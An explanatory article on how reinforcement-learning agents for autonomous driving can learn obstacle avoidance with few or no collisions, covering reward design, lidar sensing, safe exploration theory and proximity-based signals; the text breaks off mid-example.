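# Learning obstacle avoidance for autonomous driving without collision experience

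## What does it mean to learn without collision experience?

Engineers can write an automated vehicle's rules for avoiding stationary and moving obstacles by hand, or they can have a computer program learn them. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for learning by trial and error, in which the program acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts its behaviour to raise later scores. Researchers who apply it to driving usually give collisions a large negative score, so the program learns to avoid obstacles partly by hitting them.

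Learning without collision experience means training an agent on data in which its own vehicle, real or simulated, never hits anything. This is of interest because a crash that uses only a little computing time in a simulator is much more serious with a real car. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a robot that learns fast by crashing repeatedly among its examples of unacceptable results. A claim to have trained a car "without crashing" can refer to three different achievements, only one of which meets this definition.

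### A car and a parked van

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) along a narrow street, and a parked van blocks half the lane 30 metres ahead. The program that controls the car is the agent. Ten times a second, it receives an observation, such as the car's speed and the distances to nearby surfaces, and outputs an action, which here is a steering angle and some throttle or braking. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps the observation to the action. Training the agent means changing the numbers inside that network. After every action, the agent also receives a reward, which is a number computed by a rule the designer chooses, for example +1 for each metre of progress and −100 for hitting the van. An episode is one run, which ends when the car passes the van or hits it.

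The agent's objective is the sum of the rewards over the rest of the episode, with later ones counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1. If the car holds its course and speed, it reaches the van on the thirtieth step, and the penalty contributes −100 × γ²⁹ to the sum. This is about −75 when γ = 0.99, but only about −5 when γ = 0.9. In the second case, progress over the same 30 metres adds nearly +10, so a car that drove straight into the van would still score higher than one that never moved. The value of a situation is the discounted sum the agent can expect from there on if it keeps to its current policy. Most algorithms estimate these values from past episodes and shift the policy towards actions that lead to situations of higher value.

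Emuna, Borowsky and Biess (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Human-Like Driving Policies in Collision Avoidance Tasks*, set up a simulated task much like this one, with seventeen barricades along a 4.7 km two-lane road. Their agent controlled steering and a combined brake and accelerator. It received a reward of −100 if it hit a barricade, left the road, dropped below 5 km/h or drove in the wrong direction, any of which ended the episode. The rest of the reward depended on how closely the car matched a human driver's speed and lane position and how smoothly it moved.

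At the start of training, the numbers in the network are more or less arbitrary, and so are the agent's actions. Exploration means trying actions whose results the agent does not yet know, in order to learn from them. If the −100 on impact is the only signal that concerns the van, the agent earns the same reward whether the car clears the van by two metres or two centimetres. Until an episode ends in an impact, nothing in the data marks the van as a thing to avoid, and driving straight at it looks as good as any other route. An agent that happened never to hit the van would have avoided it by luck, without learning anything about vans.

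One collision is rarely enough. In the simplest algorithms, the first crash lowers only the value of the last situation before contact, and the low value spreads to earlier situations only through further crashes or further visits to the same stretch of road. The car covers a metre per step and needs a little over 6 metres to stop at a deceleration of 8 m/s², so a warning that has spread back only three or four steps comes too late for the car to stop. Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, stated that a robot must experience collisions during training to learn to avoid them. This is correct for an agent that starts from random actions and is penalised only on impact, but it may not hold under other training signals.

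Crashes continue even after the agent has good estimates. In a common form of exploration, the agent takes its best-rated action most of the time and a random one with a small probability ε. At ε = 5%, about four in five approaches of 30 steps include at least one random action. In the experiments of *Assured RL* (2020), an agent using standard Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of value for each action in each situation, kept bumping into walls because of these random actions. It could do so even when its estimate for the action was already minus infinity, since random actions are chosen without regard to the estimates. Another agent, which discarded actions that had proved unsafe, learned its route about as fast, and its count of bumps levelled off after an initial rise. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, García and Fernández (2015) described most exploration methods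 as "blind to the risk of actions" and warned that random exploration can damage or injure the learning system or things around it.

### What a range sensor returns

A range sensor can detect the van long before the car touches it. Range sensors, such as lidar, radar and ultrasound, measure the distance to the nearest surface in each direction. Lidar does this by timing the reflections of laser pulses, as *AutoVRL* (2023) explains for a simulated ground vehicle. Because the pulse travels out and back, a reflection that arrives after 200 billionths of a second comes from a surface about 30 metres away.

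The agent receives a list of numbers. In ROS, a widely used collection of robot software, a *LaserScan* message contains the first and last angles, the step between angles, the shortest and longest distances the sensor can measure, and the measured distances in metres. Software that reads the message should discard any distance outside the sensor's limits, and a discarded value is not evidence of an open road. The robot in *SAFER* (2022) received 360 lidar distances, one per degree, and three ultrasonic readings, one from straight ahead and one from 45° to either side. Its designers added the ultrasonic readings to detect glass.

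A simulator produces the same list by ray casting. It knows the shape and position of every object in its scene, so it can calculate what a sensor would have measured. *LiDAR View Synthesis for Robust Vehicle Navigation Without Expert Labels* (2023) gives the ray as

r(t) = o + t·d, with t ≥ 0,

where o is the position of the virtual sensor and d is a direction of length one. The simulator looks for the points at which this line meets a surface and keeps the nearest, which is also the rule in *FGGS-LiDAR* (2025); because d has length one, the value of t at that point is the distance. Suppose the rear of the van is a flat panel 20 metres ahead, reaching from the car's centre line to 2 metres right of it. The ray straight ahead returns 20.00 metres. A ray 5° to the right strikes the panel 1.75 metres off the centre line and returns 20.08 metres. At 6° the ray would cross the plane of the panel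 2.10 metres off the line, so it misses, and it runs on until it meets something else or reaches its maximum length. In the list, the edge of the van is that jump between two neighbouring numbers.

A range sensor with too few rays can miss obstacles. Emuna and colleagues used a sensor that cast 288 rays, 1.25° apart, up to 300 metres in every direction, and each ray returned the distance to the nearest obstacle or road boundary. *Simulated Autonomous Driving in a Realistic Driving Environment using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) used only 25 rays, which covered 180° and reached up to 12 metres. Those rays are 7.5° apart, so the gaps between them are about 1.6 metres wide at full range, enough to hide a pedestrian. At that agent's target speed of 8 metres per second, a 12-metre range also gives only a second and a half of warning. Simulators can produce far denser scans. The default lidar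 in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, casts 56,000 rays a second from 32 lasers, according to its documentation, *Cameras and sensors*.

Computed distances are cleaner than measured ones, so the simulated lidar in *LiDAR View Synthesis* adds random noise to each point and drops about 20% of the points. Simplified shapes also introduce errors. Kazemkhani, Pandya and colleagues (2024) note that their driving simulator, *GPUDrive*, represents every object as a box of fixed height, so its rays cannot pass over the bonnet of a car, although a real line of sight often can.

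An agent with a range sensor may still have learned from collisions. The agent of Emuna and colleagues received all 288 distances on every step, but its reward was not computed from them. It learned to keep clear of a barricade from the reward of −100 on contact and the reward for staying close to the path of a human driver on the same road. Distances spare the agent a crash only if the designer also uses them in some other way, for example to lower the reward as the gap closes or to trigger a safety filter, a component that replaces an action that could lead to a collision.

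### Three claims about crashes

The most modest of the three claims is that no physical crashes occurred. A team could train a policy entirely in simulation, where its virtual hatchback hits virtual vans 40,000 times, and then install it in a real hatchback that completes a month on a test track without a collision. This removes the risk of injury and damage during training, but the training data are still full of collisions, and the team now carries the risk that real brakes, vans and lidar differ from the simulated ones. Simulation is attractive because current simulators are fast. GPUDrive runs more than a million steps per second, so at the ten steps per second of driving used in the van example, it simulates over a day of driving for every second of computing.

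In the stronger, strict sense, learning without collision experience means training with no crashes at all, simulated or real. For example, a car might learn on a closed lot while a separate system brakes before the gap to an obstacle becomes too short for a stop. After 200 hours, the car has hit nothing, and the team has used no simulator. This approach removes the risk of harm even when a real vehicle does the exploring, and it doesn't depend on how a simulator models crashes. However, the team has no data on what happens past the point where the braking system steps in.

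A claim that an agent learned without collisions can rest on a count or on a proof, and the two may differ. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Chance-constrained Model Predictive Control* (2021) reports "perfect safety" over a million training steps for an agent whose actions pass through a guide that predicts their consequences. The paper's proof gives a weaker guarantee, that the expected number of unsafe states over T steps is at most εT, where ε is a tolerance the designer sets. If ε is one in ten thousand, this bound allows an average of a hundred unsafe states in a million steps. In the experiments that achieved perfect safety, the designers also shrank the permitted region to leave a buffer before the truly unsafe one.

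Learning without collision experience can also mean that the agent received no penalty for crashing. For example, a simulated car might earn a point for reaching the end of the street and nothing otherwise, and pass through any vehicle it steers into. This removes the risk that a badly chosen penalty distorts what the agent learns, but the risk of collision remains. (If the penalty is too large, a car may learn that the safest course is to stay parked.) The reported experiments with GPUDrive came close to this arrangement. Kazemkhani and colleagues gave each agent 1 for reaching its goal and 0 otherwise, and did not use the available collision penalties. The trained agents reached 95% of their goals on a subset of 1,000 training scenes, and the researchers called them "extremely aggressive" in pursuing those goals. One would expect such behaviour from this reward, although the observation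 alone does not establish the cause.

The rule for ending episodes can also penalize a crash. GPUDrive has an option to end an agent's episode when it collides. With this option on, an agent that crashes loses the point it could still have earned, which acts as a penalty even though the reward contains no negative numbers. One therefore needs to know both the reward formula and the rule for ending episodes to tell whether crashes were penalized.

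An agent that never crashed in training also never crashed physically. The absence of a collision penalty doesn't imply that the agent avoided either kind of crash. An agent that hits ten thousand simulated vans without penalty still fits two of the three descriptions, no physical crashes and no collision penalty, even though its training consists largely of collisions.

### Safety in training and safety afterwards

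All three claims describe the training and do not establish how the finished policy will drive. García and Fernández defined safe reinforcement learning as learning in which it is important to respect safety constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes", so the definition includes methods that respect them in only one of the two. A constraint is a stated limit, such as a minimum gap to any obstacle, and a step that breaks it is a constraint violation whether or not anything collides. Researchers need to count violations that occur during learning (training-time violations) separately from those of the finished policy.

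The hatchback that hit 40,000 virtual vans shows that unsafe training can produce a safe policy, at least if its month without a crash on the track is representative. Training without crashes can also produce an unsafe policy, as could happen with the car on the closed lot. If the braking system stopped that car before every obstacle and the reward didn't penalize these interventions, the policy may never have learned to slow down. In that case, the car would hit obstacles once the braking system was removed.

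In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021) distinguished safety during training from safety after it. They wrote that much recent research had produced policies that were safe after training, but that safety during training remained an open problem. Their own method uses an intervention mechanism to protect the agent as it learns, and they gave one guarantee for training and another for deployment without the mechanism. Testing the agent with the mechanism still active could not have supported the deployment guarantee.

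The survey *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) likewise separates methods that may violate constraints during training from methods that guarantee safety throughout it. It adds that agents ordinarily need to learn from failures, even in safe reinforcement learning. Five years after Wagener and colleagues' work, *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes safety during training as a central challenge. The reason it gives is that an agent that does not know exactly how its surroundings respond cannot be certain of the result of any action, so every action is in a sense exploratory, even a cautious one.

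The experiments in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2021) support this distinction. They compared a method that plans with a learned model of its surroundings against methods that learn without one. On a simulated running robot with a speed limit, the model-based method broke the limit in fewer than 2 of its 100 training episodes. The methods without a model broke it far more often, regardless of how safe their final policies were. On a simulated racing car that learned from images, no method avoided violations entirely, because the task permitted none and early exploration was bound to cause some. The model-based method still had significantly fewer violations than the others.

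## Does an agent have to crash to learn what to avoid?

The main argument that an agent has to crash is that it can learn the result of an action only by taking it. Kahn and colleagues started from this argument and reasoned that if a robot has to collide to learn to avoid collisions, it should do so at low speed, where collisions do little damage. The opposing argument is that a crash shows only that a certain action in a certain situation ended badly. A designer may be able to supply the same information from knowledge of distances, the vehicle's brakes, or a backup that can stop the vehicle in time.

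### Learning from slow collisions

The robots of Kahn and colleagues steered with the help of a collision predictor, a neural network that takes a camera image and a planned sequence of movements and outputs the probability that the robot will hit something while carrying out the plan. Each robot collected its own training data. Software cut every run into short stretches and labelled each 1 if it contained a collision and 0 if not.

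A single network can make a confident but wrong prediction about a scene unlike any in its training data. The researchers therefore trained a group of networks by bootstrapping, in which each network learns from its own random sample of the data, drawn with replacement. The networks' predictions tend to agree on familiar scenes and differ on unfamiliar ones. Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units of a network each time it makes a prediction, added further variation with little extra computation. The researchers used 50 networks in simulation but only 5 on the real robots, which had to plan in real time.

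The robot plans with a probability P that rises with the disagreement:

P = L(m + λs), where L(y) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ʸ).

Here m is the mean of the networks' raw outputs, s is their standard deviation, and the designer chooses λ to set the degree of caution. The function L turns any number into a probability. Suppose m = −2 and λ = 1. In a familiar corridor where s = 0.5, P is L(−1.5), or about 0.18. In an unfamiliar room where s = 3, P is L(1), or about 0.73, although m is the same.

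Each plan's total penalty has two parts. One is for falling short at the task, for example by flying below the target speed. The other is for collision and equals P × c × v², where v is the robot's speed and c is a weight. Because speed is squared, halving it offsets a fourfold rise in P. In the example, the robot would have to cross the unfamiliar room at half its corridor speed to face the same collision penalty. At each step, the robot compares a fixed set of plans (190 straight flights for the flying robot, 49 curves for the car), carries out the first action of the plan with the lowest total penalty, and plans again. It starts slowly, collides at low speed, retrains on those collisions, and speeds up where the networks' predictions have come to agree.

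Kahn and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated quadrotor, a helicopter with four rotors, which had to fly past a single cylinder at 0.5 metres per second. With λ = 0, it came close to the target speed but had high-speed collisions during training. A larger λ made its collisions slower, although too large a value reduced its final performance. To test whether any extra caution would work as well, the researchers replaced the disagreement between the networks with a constant. Constants of 0.1, 1 and 10 made training no safer, and a constant of 100 made it safer but left the robot much worse at its task. Raising the weight c did not help either, probably because a predictor with few crashes in its data gives low collision probabilities almost everywhere, and a large weight multiplied by a probability near zero is still small.

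A real quadrotor flying around one obstacle at a target speed of 1.6 metres per second had substantially fewer collisions over five repetitions when it accounted for uncertainty, especially at higher speeds, but it also learned more slowly and fell short of the desired performance. The other test vehicle was a one-tenth-scale radio-controlled car with impact switches on its front. It learned from about 15 minutes of driving per experiment and was allowed to hit things at full speed. It had 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 metres per second when its planning accounted for uncertainty, but this is weak evidence because it comes from only two repetitions. With or without accounting for uncertainty, the trained car completed almost 70% of its runs without a collision.

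This approach makes each crash less damaging but accepts that crashes will happen. That is reasonable for a toy-sized car that bumps into a wall at less than walking pace, but it is hard to see how a crash between a full-size car and a cyclist could be made similarly minor.

### Learning to fly by crashing

Gandhi, Pinto and Gupta (2017), in *Learning to Fly by Crashing*, set out to collect as many crashes as they could. They argued that recordings of human pilots contain no examples of what to avoid, because people do not fly into avoidable obstacles. Their small drone flew straight in a random direction until it hit something, then returned to its starting point and chose another direction. It crashed 11,500 times in 20 indoor environments over 40 hours of flying. This was practical because the drone's protective hulls were cheap and easy to replace.

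An accelerometer recorded the moment of each impact. Software labelled the images from the start of each flight as safe to fly towards and those from just before the impact as unsafe, and left out the images in between. A neural network then learned from these labels, without a reward, to tell the two groups apart. To steer, the drone applied the network to the whole camera image and to its left and right parts. It flew forward if the network rated the way ahead as safe, and otherwise turned towards the side the network rated safer.

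Gandhi and colleagues tested the drone in six environments, two of which had appeared in training. In all six, it flew farther before a collision than a drone that steered by distances estimated from a single camera image. The largest relative difference was in a corridor with a glass door, where it averaged 27.9 metres and the other drone averaged 3.1. People who steered by the same camera view did better than the drone in four of the environments. The drone did better in the other two, a narrow hallway and the same hallway with chairs in it.

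The glass door is the best evidence here for learning from crashes. Glass caused the system that estimated distances from a picture to overestimate the distance to the nearest obstacle, whereas the crashing drone's training data included its own collisions with glass. Because those distances were estimated rather than measured, the comparison does not show that crash data are better than a range sensor's measurements, although lidar can also miss glass.

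### What a crash adds to the data

In both projects, the collisions determined which images and actions the software labelled as dangerous. Nothing in either training procedure requires the label to come from an impact. Kahn and colleagues had already departed from this with their real quadrotor. To protect the aircraft, a human pilot took over if a crash was imminent, and the algorithm recorded each takeover as a collision. At least some of the "collisions" from which the quadrotor learned were therefore a pilot's predictions. (Its training data were not free of crashes, since they began with six flights by a human pilot, two of which ended in one.)

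A designer can also derive the label from geometry and dynamics. A car at speed v that brakes with constant deceleration a stops within a distance of

d = v² / (2a).

A car approaching a parked van at 10 metres per second needs 6.25 metres to stop if it can brake at 8 m/s². Software can therefore label every head-on approach at that speed with a shorter gap as too late to brake, and the agent can learn from these labels without touching the van. An emergency braking system can also provide labels, since each intervention identifies an action that was about to cause a collision. Some agents learn instead from accident-free records of human driving.

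Much of the information in a crash label is the distance to the obstacle. *Collision Replay* (2021) compared near-or-far labels like those of Gandhi and colleagues with labels that count the steps remaining before a collision. When a network sorted images by step count, its distance estimates had an average error about 5% lower than that of the best near-or-far network and less than half that of the worst. Another version, which output the number of steps directly, did worse than most of the near-or-far networks, so the advantage depends on how the network is trained. All of these networks used collisions to estimate distances that a range sensor measures directly.

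Labels made without crashes are only as accurate as the assumptions used to make them. If the same car can brake at only 4 m/s² on a wet road, it needs 12.5 metres to stop, and labels that assume 8 m/s² would wrongly mark gaps between 6.25 and 12.5 metres as safe. Crash labels avoid this problem because a collision with a glass door is recorded even if the designer never considered glass. This is the best reason to want some crash data even where other labels are available. Without crashes, the designer needs another way to check the assumptions.

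### What safe exploration requires

Suppose an agent knows nothing about its surroundings except the results of actions it has already tried. Two streets are identical except that a certain manoeuvre is harmless in one and causes a crash in the other. Until the agent tries the manoeuvre, its data are the same in both streets, so it cannot determine which one it is in. If it refuses to try, it also gives up the manoeuvre where it is harmless, and if it refuses every untried action, it never starts driving.

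Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) write in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* that "unsafe events during training are unavoidable" for agents that have no model of their surroundings, but they show that the number of these events can be bounded. In their simplest setting, an agent repeatedly chooses from a list of actions. After each choice it receives a damage signal D, which is 1 if the action did harm and 0 otherwise. Each action a does harm with an unknown probability μₐ, and the agent has to find every action for which μₐ is above zero.

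The method is to try actions and permanently discard any that does harm. It never discards a safe action, because a safe action never produces D = 1. It takes 1/μₐ tries on average for an unsafe action to do harm for the first time. The exposure, which is the number of times the agent takes an unsafe action, therefore has a limit that does not grow with the length of training:

E[exposure] ≤ Σ 1/μₐ, summed over the unsafe actions.

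For example, suppose three of a car's manoeuvres are unsafe. The first causes a crash every time, the second half the time, and the third one time in a hundred. The agent takes unsafe manoeuvres no more than 1 + 2 + 100 = 103 times on average, and nearly all of those are the third manoeuvre. It crashes at most three times, once for each manoeuvre.

Driving involves far more than a handful of combinations of situation and action, so an agent that cannot generalise from one to another would need many more than three crashes, one for each unsafe combination. If the designer accepts actions that have a small probability of causing harm, the agent must do more harm while learning, because a single harmful result no longer shows that an action is unacceptable. The agent has to see several such results before it can discard an action, and it may still discard some acceptable ones by mistake.

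In driving, harm may come many steps after the action that made it inevitable. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) deals with this delay by giving the agent a damage budget of k units and defining a barrier function, B(s, k, a). B is 0 if taking action a in situation s and then following the policy is certain to cause no more than k units of damage. If there is any chance of more, B is minus infinity, which no amount of reward can outweigh. The agent learns this function from the damage signal alone. *Assured RL* concludes that agents in general need such a signal in addition to the reward.

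A separate damage signal helps reconcile the two positions because events other than damage can trigger it. A designer can set D = 1 whenever the gap to an obstacle falls below twice the stopping distance, and have the car brake then. The agent still experiences some "unsafe events", as the theory requires, but none has to be a collision. This works only because the designer already knows that short gaps come before collisions and that the brakes will stop the car in time.

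Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, set out what such prior knowledge has to achieve. They noted that most exploration methods assume an agent can get from any situation to any other, and so can recover from any mistake. This assumption fails for most physical machines. A crashed helicopter, for example, cannot take off again. They replaced the assumption with a weaker requirement called δ-safety. An exploration policy is δ-safe if, when the operator ends the experiment, the agent can follow some return policy back to its starting point with a probability of at least δ. One of their examples is a driver learning to drive well on snow, who drives slowly to a wide open space before testing the car's limits.

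Moldovan and Abbeel's algorithm takes as an input a belief about how the agent's surroundings respond to its actions, because the agent cannot calculate its chance of getting back without one. This belief usually also has to connect different situations, so that an agent that hits a parked lorry learns something about parked vans too. The agent can then learn about an action before taking it, which the researchers consider critical for safety.

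Setting out can be unsafe even when the agent is sure that a way back exists. In one of their counterexamples, the agent considers two routes equally likely to be the right one, and no single plan for getting back works in both cases.

Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, so no known method can do it efficiently for all large problems. The algorithm therefore checks a stricter condition that is easier to calculate, which may rule out some safe exploration. Its guarantee also depends on the belief, so if the belief is wrong about ice, the agent's true chance of getting back may be far below δ.

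An agent can start with only partial knowledge of its surroundings. In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016), a rover on unknown terrain starts from a few points that the designer knows are safe. A statistical model predicts the safety of unvisited points from nearby ones, and the rover moves only to points that the model rates as safe. A car could similarly start at low speed in an empty lot, if what it learns there also holds at slightly higher speeds.

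### Removing the collision penalty

In *DriveVLM-RL*, Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tried to supply the missing knowledge with vision-language models, which are neural networks trained on images together with text. During training in the CARLA simulator, one model compares an overhead view of the traffic with two sentences. The score rises as the view more closely matches "the road is clear with no car accidents" and falls as it more closely matches "two cars have collided with each other on the road". When an object detector finds a pedestrian, cyclist, motorcycle or animal, a larger model receives the latest camera frames and selects a description of the danger, such as a pedestrian crossing ahead. The score falls as the camera image more closely matches this description.

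The score sets the agent's target speed, which drops to zero when the danger is greatest. At each step, the agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 based on how well it keeps to this speed, its lane and the direction of the road, and on how steadily it drives. The finished policy runs without the vision-language models.

In the main experiments, a collision also brought a large penalty. One of Huang and colleagues' comparison agents received −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, so its only feedback came from crashes. It covered an average of 14 metres per episode in training and completed none of its test routes. An agent penalised only for crashing can learn to avoid collisions by hardly moving.

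In a further experiment, the researchers removed the collision penalty and retrained three methods, each with three random seeds (the numbers that initialize the random choices in training). *VLM-RL*, an earlier method from the same group, uses only the overhead view and the two fixed sentences. *ChatScene-PPO* uses a hand-written reward for smooth driving. The table gives averages and standard deviations over the seeds. Vulnerable road users are pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

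| Method | Share of episodes with a vehicle collision, at the end of training | Collisions with vulnerable road users during training |
|---|---|---|
| DriveVLM-RL | 0.230 ± 0.053 | 476 ± 175.5 |
| VLM-RL | 0.170 ± 0.056 | 608 ± 34.5 |
| ChatScene-PPO | 0.813 ± 0.100 | 556 ± 11.1 |

All three agents kept crashing throughout training, so the experiment tests learning without a penalty for collisions rather than learning without collision experience. Huang and colleagues describe the count of 476 as part of a "decisive advantage" for their method in protecting vulnerable road users, but the results vary too much between seeds to support that claim. One standard deviation on either side of 476 gives a range of about 301 to 652, which includes the averages of both other methods. With three seeds, the standard error of the average is about 101, larger than the difference of 80 from ChatScene-PPO.

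DriveVLM-RL also had a higher rate of collisions with other vehicles than VLM-RL. Huang and colleagues attribute VLM-RL's mixed results to its fixed sentences, which describe accidents between cars and do not mention pedestrians or cyclists. If they are right, this is another case in which the quality of the labels was limited by the knowledge used to produce them. The better evidence for DriveVLM-RL comes from tests of the finished policies, where its collisions happened at an average of 0.69 km/h, compared with 4.59 km/h for VLM-RL and 3.91 km/h for ChatScene-PPO. The lower speed is consistent with the agent having learned to brake before contact, although these averages also varied widely between seeds.

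### Ending an episode as a hidden penalty

Without the penalty, hitting a vehicle still ended the episode and so cost the agent its later rewards, as with the GPUDrive option. Suppose, for illustration, that the agent earns 0.5 on every step and that the discount factor is 0.99. If the episode continues indefinitely, the discounted sum of its rewards is

0.5 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 0.5 / (1 − 0.99) = 50.

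If the episode ends, the agent receives no further reward. It loses a value of about 50, so ending the episode affects its choices much like a penalty of −50 after which it could keep driving.

The agent learns about the loss through its ordinary learning rule. Many algorithms adjust the value of a situation towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next situation. When an episode ends there is no next situation, so the algorithm uses zero instead. The low value then spreads back to earlier situations, as it would after an explicit penalty. The simulator starts a new episode straight away, but rewards from the new episode do not count towards the old one.

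The size and sign of this hidden penalty depend on the other rewards. The car in the parked-van example earns +1 for each metre and covers one metre per step. On an endless road with the same discount factor, it would lose 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100 in discounted future reward if its episode ended, as much as the explicit penalty for hitting the van. An agent that instead loses 0.5 on every step, perhaps to encourage it to hurry, avoids a future loss of 50 by crashing at once.

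In Huang and colleagues' experiment, collisions with vulnerable road users carried no penalty and did not end the episode. These collisions are therefore a better test than vehicle collisions of whether an agent can learn avoidance from the rest of its reward, and every method had hundreds of them. The vehicle collision rates are harder to interpret because the low rates of DriveVLM-RL and VLM-RL may be due partly to their rewards for safe driving and partly to the rule that ended their episodes.

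Ending episodes at a collision was not sufficient by itself, since ChatScene-PPO trained under the same rule and still hit vehicles in about 81% of its episodes. But ChatScene-PPO also used a different reward and learning algorithm, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the rule. Measuring that effect would require training the same agent twice with the same reward, once with episodes that end at a collision and once with episodes that continue after one.

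## How can distance readings replace a crash signal?

A proximity signal is a number, computed from distance and often speed, that measures how near the vehicle is to a collision. It lets a designer mark a situation as dangerous while the car can still avoid the impact, but the designer must choose a rule for converting distance into danger. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that safety standards such as ISO 26262 do not define safety in a way that settles this choice.

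### From distance to stopping margin

The simplest rule compares the smallest distance reading with a fixed threshold d₀:

signal = 1 if min(d₁, …, dₙ) < d₀, and 0 otherwise.

*Integrated Automated Car Following and Lane-changing control* (2026) uses one threshold for the sideways distance to other vehicles, another for the distance along the road, and a third for the distance to the road's edge. Separate thresholds make sense because a car one metre to the side is normal in traffic, but a car one metre ahead is not.

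A fixed distance threshold does not adjust for speed. Suppose a car approaches a parked van at 15 m/s (54 km/h), needs 0.5 seconds to react, and brakes at 6 m/s². It travels 15 × 0.5 = 7.5 metres before the brakes act and another 15² / (2 × 6) = 18.75 metres while braking, so it needs 26.25 metres to stop. With a 10-metre threshold, the car has only 2.5 metres left when it starts braking and hits the van at about 14 m/s. The same threshold is adequate up to about 8.4 m/s (30 km/h). At 2 m/s, the car can stop within 1.33 metres, so the warning comes much earlier than necessary.

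An inverse-distance penalty, k / min(d₁, …, dₙ), where k is a weight and d₁, …, dₙ are the distance readings, rises gradually as the gap shrinks, so the agent can learn from its data whether an action brought it nearer to an obstacle. The penalty ignores speed. It also grows without limit as the distance approaches zero, so a single very short reading can outweigh everything else in the reward unless the designer caps it.

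Time to collision accounts for speed by dividing the gap d by the closing speed, so a car 20 metres from the van and closing at 15 m/s has 1.33 seconds. The formula fails when the gap is not closing, so *How Roadside Units Enhance Intersection Safety?* (2026) divides by the larger of the closing speed and a small positive number ε.

This signal misses tailgating. If two cars travel at 15 m/s with a gap of 5 metres, the closing speed is zero, and with ε = 0.1 m/s the formula gives 50 seconds, which looks safe. But if the leading car brakes at 6 m/s² and the following car does the same half a second later, the following car needs a gap of 7.5 metres to avoid a crash. Time headway, the gap divided by the following car's speed, reveals the problem, since here it is only a third of a second. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists rewards for keeping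 a safe headway alongside penalties for a short time to collision.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Carl-Lead*, object that time to collision assumes constant velocities and that cars controlled by it tend to slow down and wait too often. Their own tests in the CARLA simulator support only part of this criticism. In regular traffic, a rule-based controller that used time to collision was slower than their learned policy at all four types of junction, but it got through more often at three of them. When merging, for example, it succeeded in 98.5% of attempts and took 9.3 seconds, compared with 95% and 6.3 seconds for the learned policy. (The controller had the advantage of exact positions and speeds for every visible vehicle.)

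No single time threshold suits all speeds either. To stop before hitting a stationary obstacle, a car needs a time to collision of at least t + v / (2a) seconds, where t is its reaction time, v its speed and a its braking deceleration. In the example, this is 1.75 seconds at 15 m/s and 3 seconds at 30 m/s.

The stopping margin uses all of these quantities:

M = d + u² / (2a) − (vt + v² / (2a)).

Here u is the speed of the vehicle ahead, which is zero for a parked van, and the formula assumes that both vehicles brake equally hard. If M is negative, the car may no longer be able to stop in time. The table applies the four signals to three situations, with the same reaction time and braking as before.

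| Situation | Smallest distance below 10 m? | Inverse distance (k = 1) | Time to collision | Stopping margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m from a parked van at 15 m/s | No | 0.05 | 1.33 s | −6.25 m |
| 5 m behind a car, both at 15 m/s | Yes | 0.2 | No limit | −2.5 m |
| 5 m from a parked van at 2 m/s | Yes | 0.2 | 2.5 s | +3.67 m |

Only the stopping margin correctly classifies the first two situations as dangerous and the last as safe, but it relies on more assumptions. Like the labels based on braking distance, it is too optimistic if the road is more slippery than the designer assumed. The formula also leaves out steering, so it can be too pessimistic when the next lane is free, and it does not cover a cyclist who rides out from the side.

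### Rewards, costs and virtual collisions

A designer can subtract a proximity signal from the reward on every step. Researchers call this a dense reward, as opposed to a sparse one, which arrives only at a crash or a goal. *LA-RL* (2025), a method for motorway driving, adds a time-to-collision term to its collision penalty because, according to the paper, rewards based only on speed and collisions may lead to erratic exploration until the car crashes, or to excessive caution.

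A dense reward can change in steps or smoothly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving in Amazon Web Services DeepRacer* tried both for a toy car. In the stepped version, the obstacle part of the reward was 0.2 when an obstacle in the car's lane was between 0.3 and 0.5 metres away. In the smooth version, it rose linearly from almost 0 at 0.25 metres to 1 at 0.5 metres. Backing off from 0.31 to 0.49 metres therefore left the stepped reward unchanged but raised the smooth one from 0.24 to 0.96. The researchers found that the smooth reward guided learning better, although they had also changed the lane reward and the weight on obstacles.

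Other designs adapt the signal to the task. *REAP* (2026), a system for automated parking, penalises predicted overlap with an obstacle and too little clearance. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives racing quadrotors a proximity penalty that depends on speed, as well as a penalty for actual collisions. The agents in *LA-RL* and the roadside-unit study also receive a collision penalty. These projects show that proximity signals can supplement a crash penalty, but not that they can replace it.

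The designer can also treat the signal as a cost, which is totalled separately from the reward and which constrained learning methods try to keep below a limit. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bases its cost for simulated motorway merging on the distance to the closest vehicle. Collisions are rare in such short simulations, but near misses are common enough to show a change in safety.

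A virtual collision is the closest substitute for a real crash. The software declares a collision while there is still a gap between the car and the obstacle, and the agent learns from the same penalty that an impact would have brought. In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles* (2019), the penalty rises exponentially as the car nears an obstacle, and the software treats a penalty of 1 or more as a collision. On a real road, the software has to declare the collision while the car still has room to stop, and a braking system or a person then has to stop it.

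### A lidar reward on three toy cars

Liang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Federated Transfer Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, used virtual collisions on three radio-controlled cars with lidar. The agent controlled only the steering. After each action, software computed the reward from the new lidar readings:

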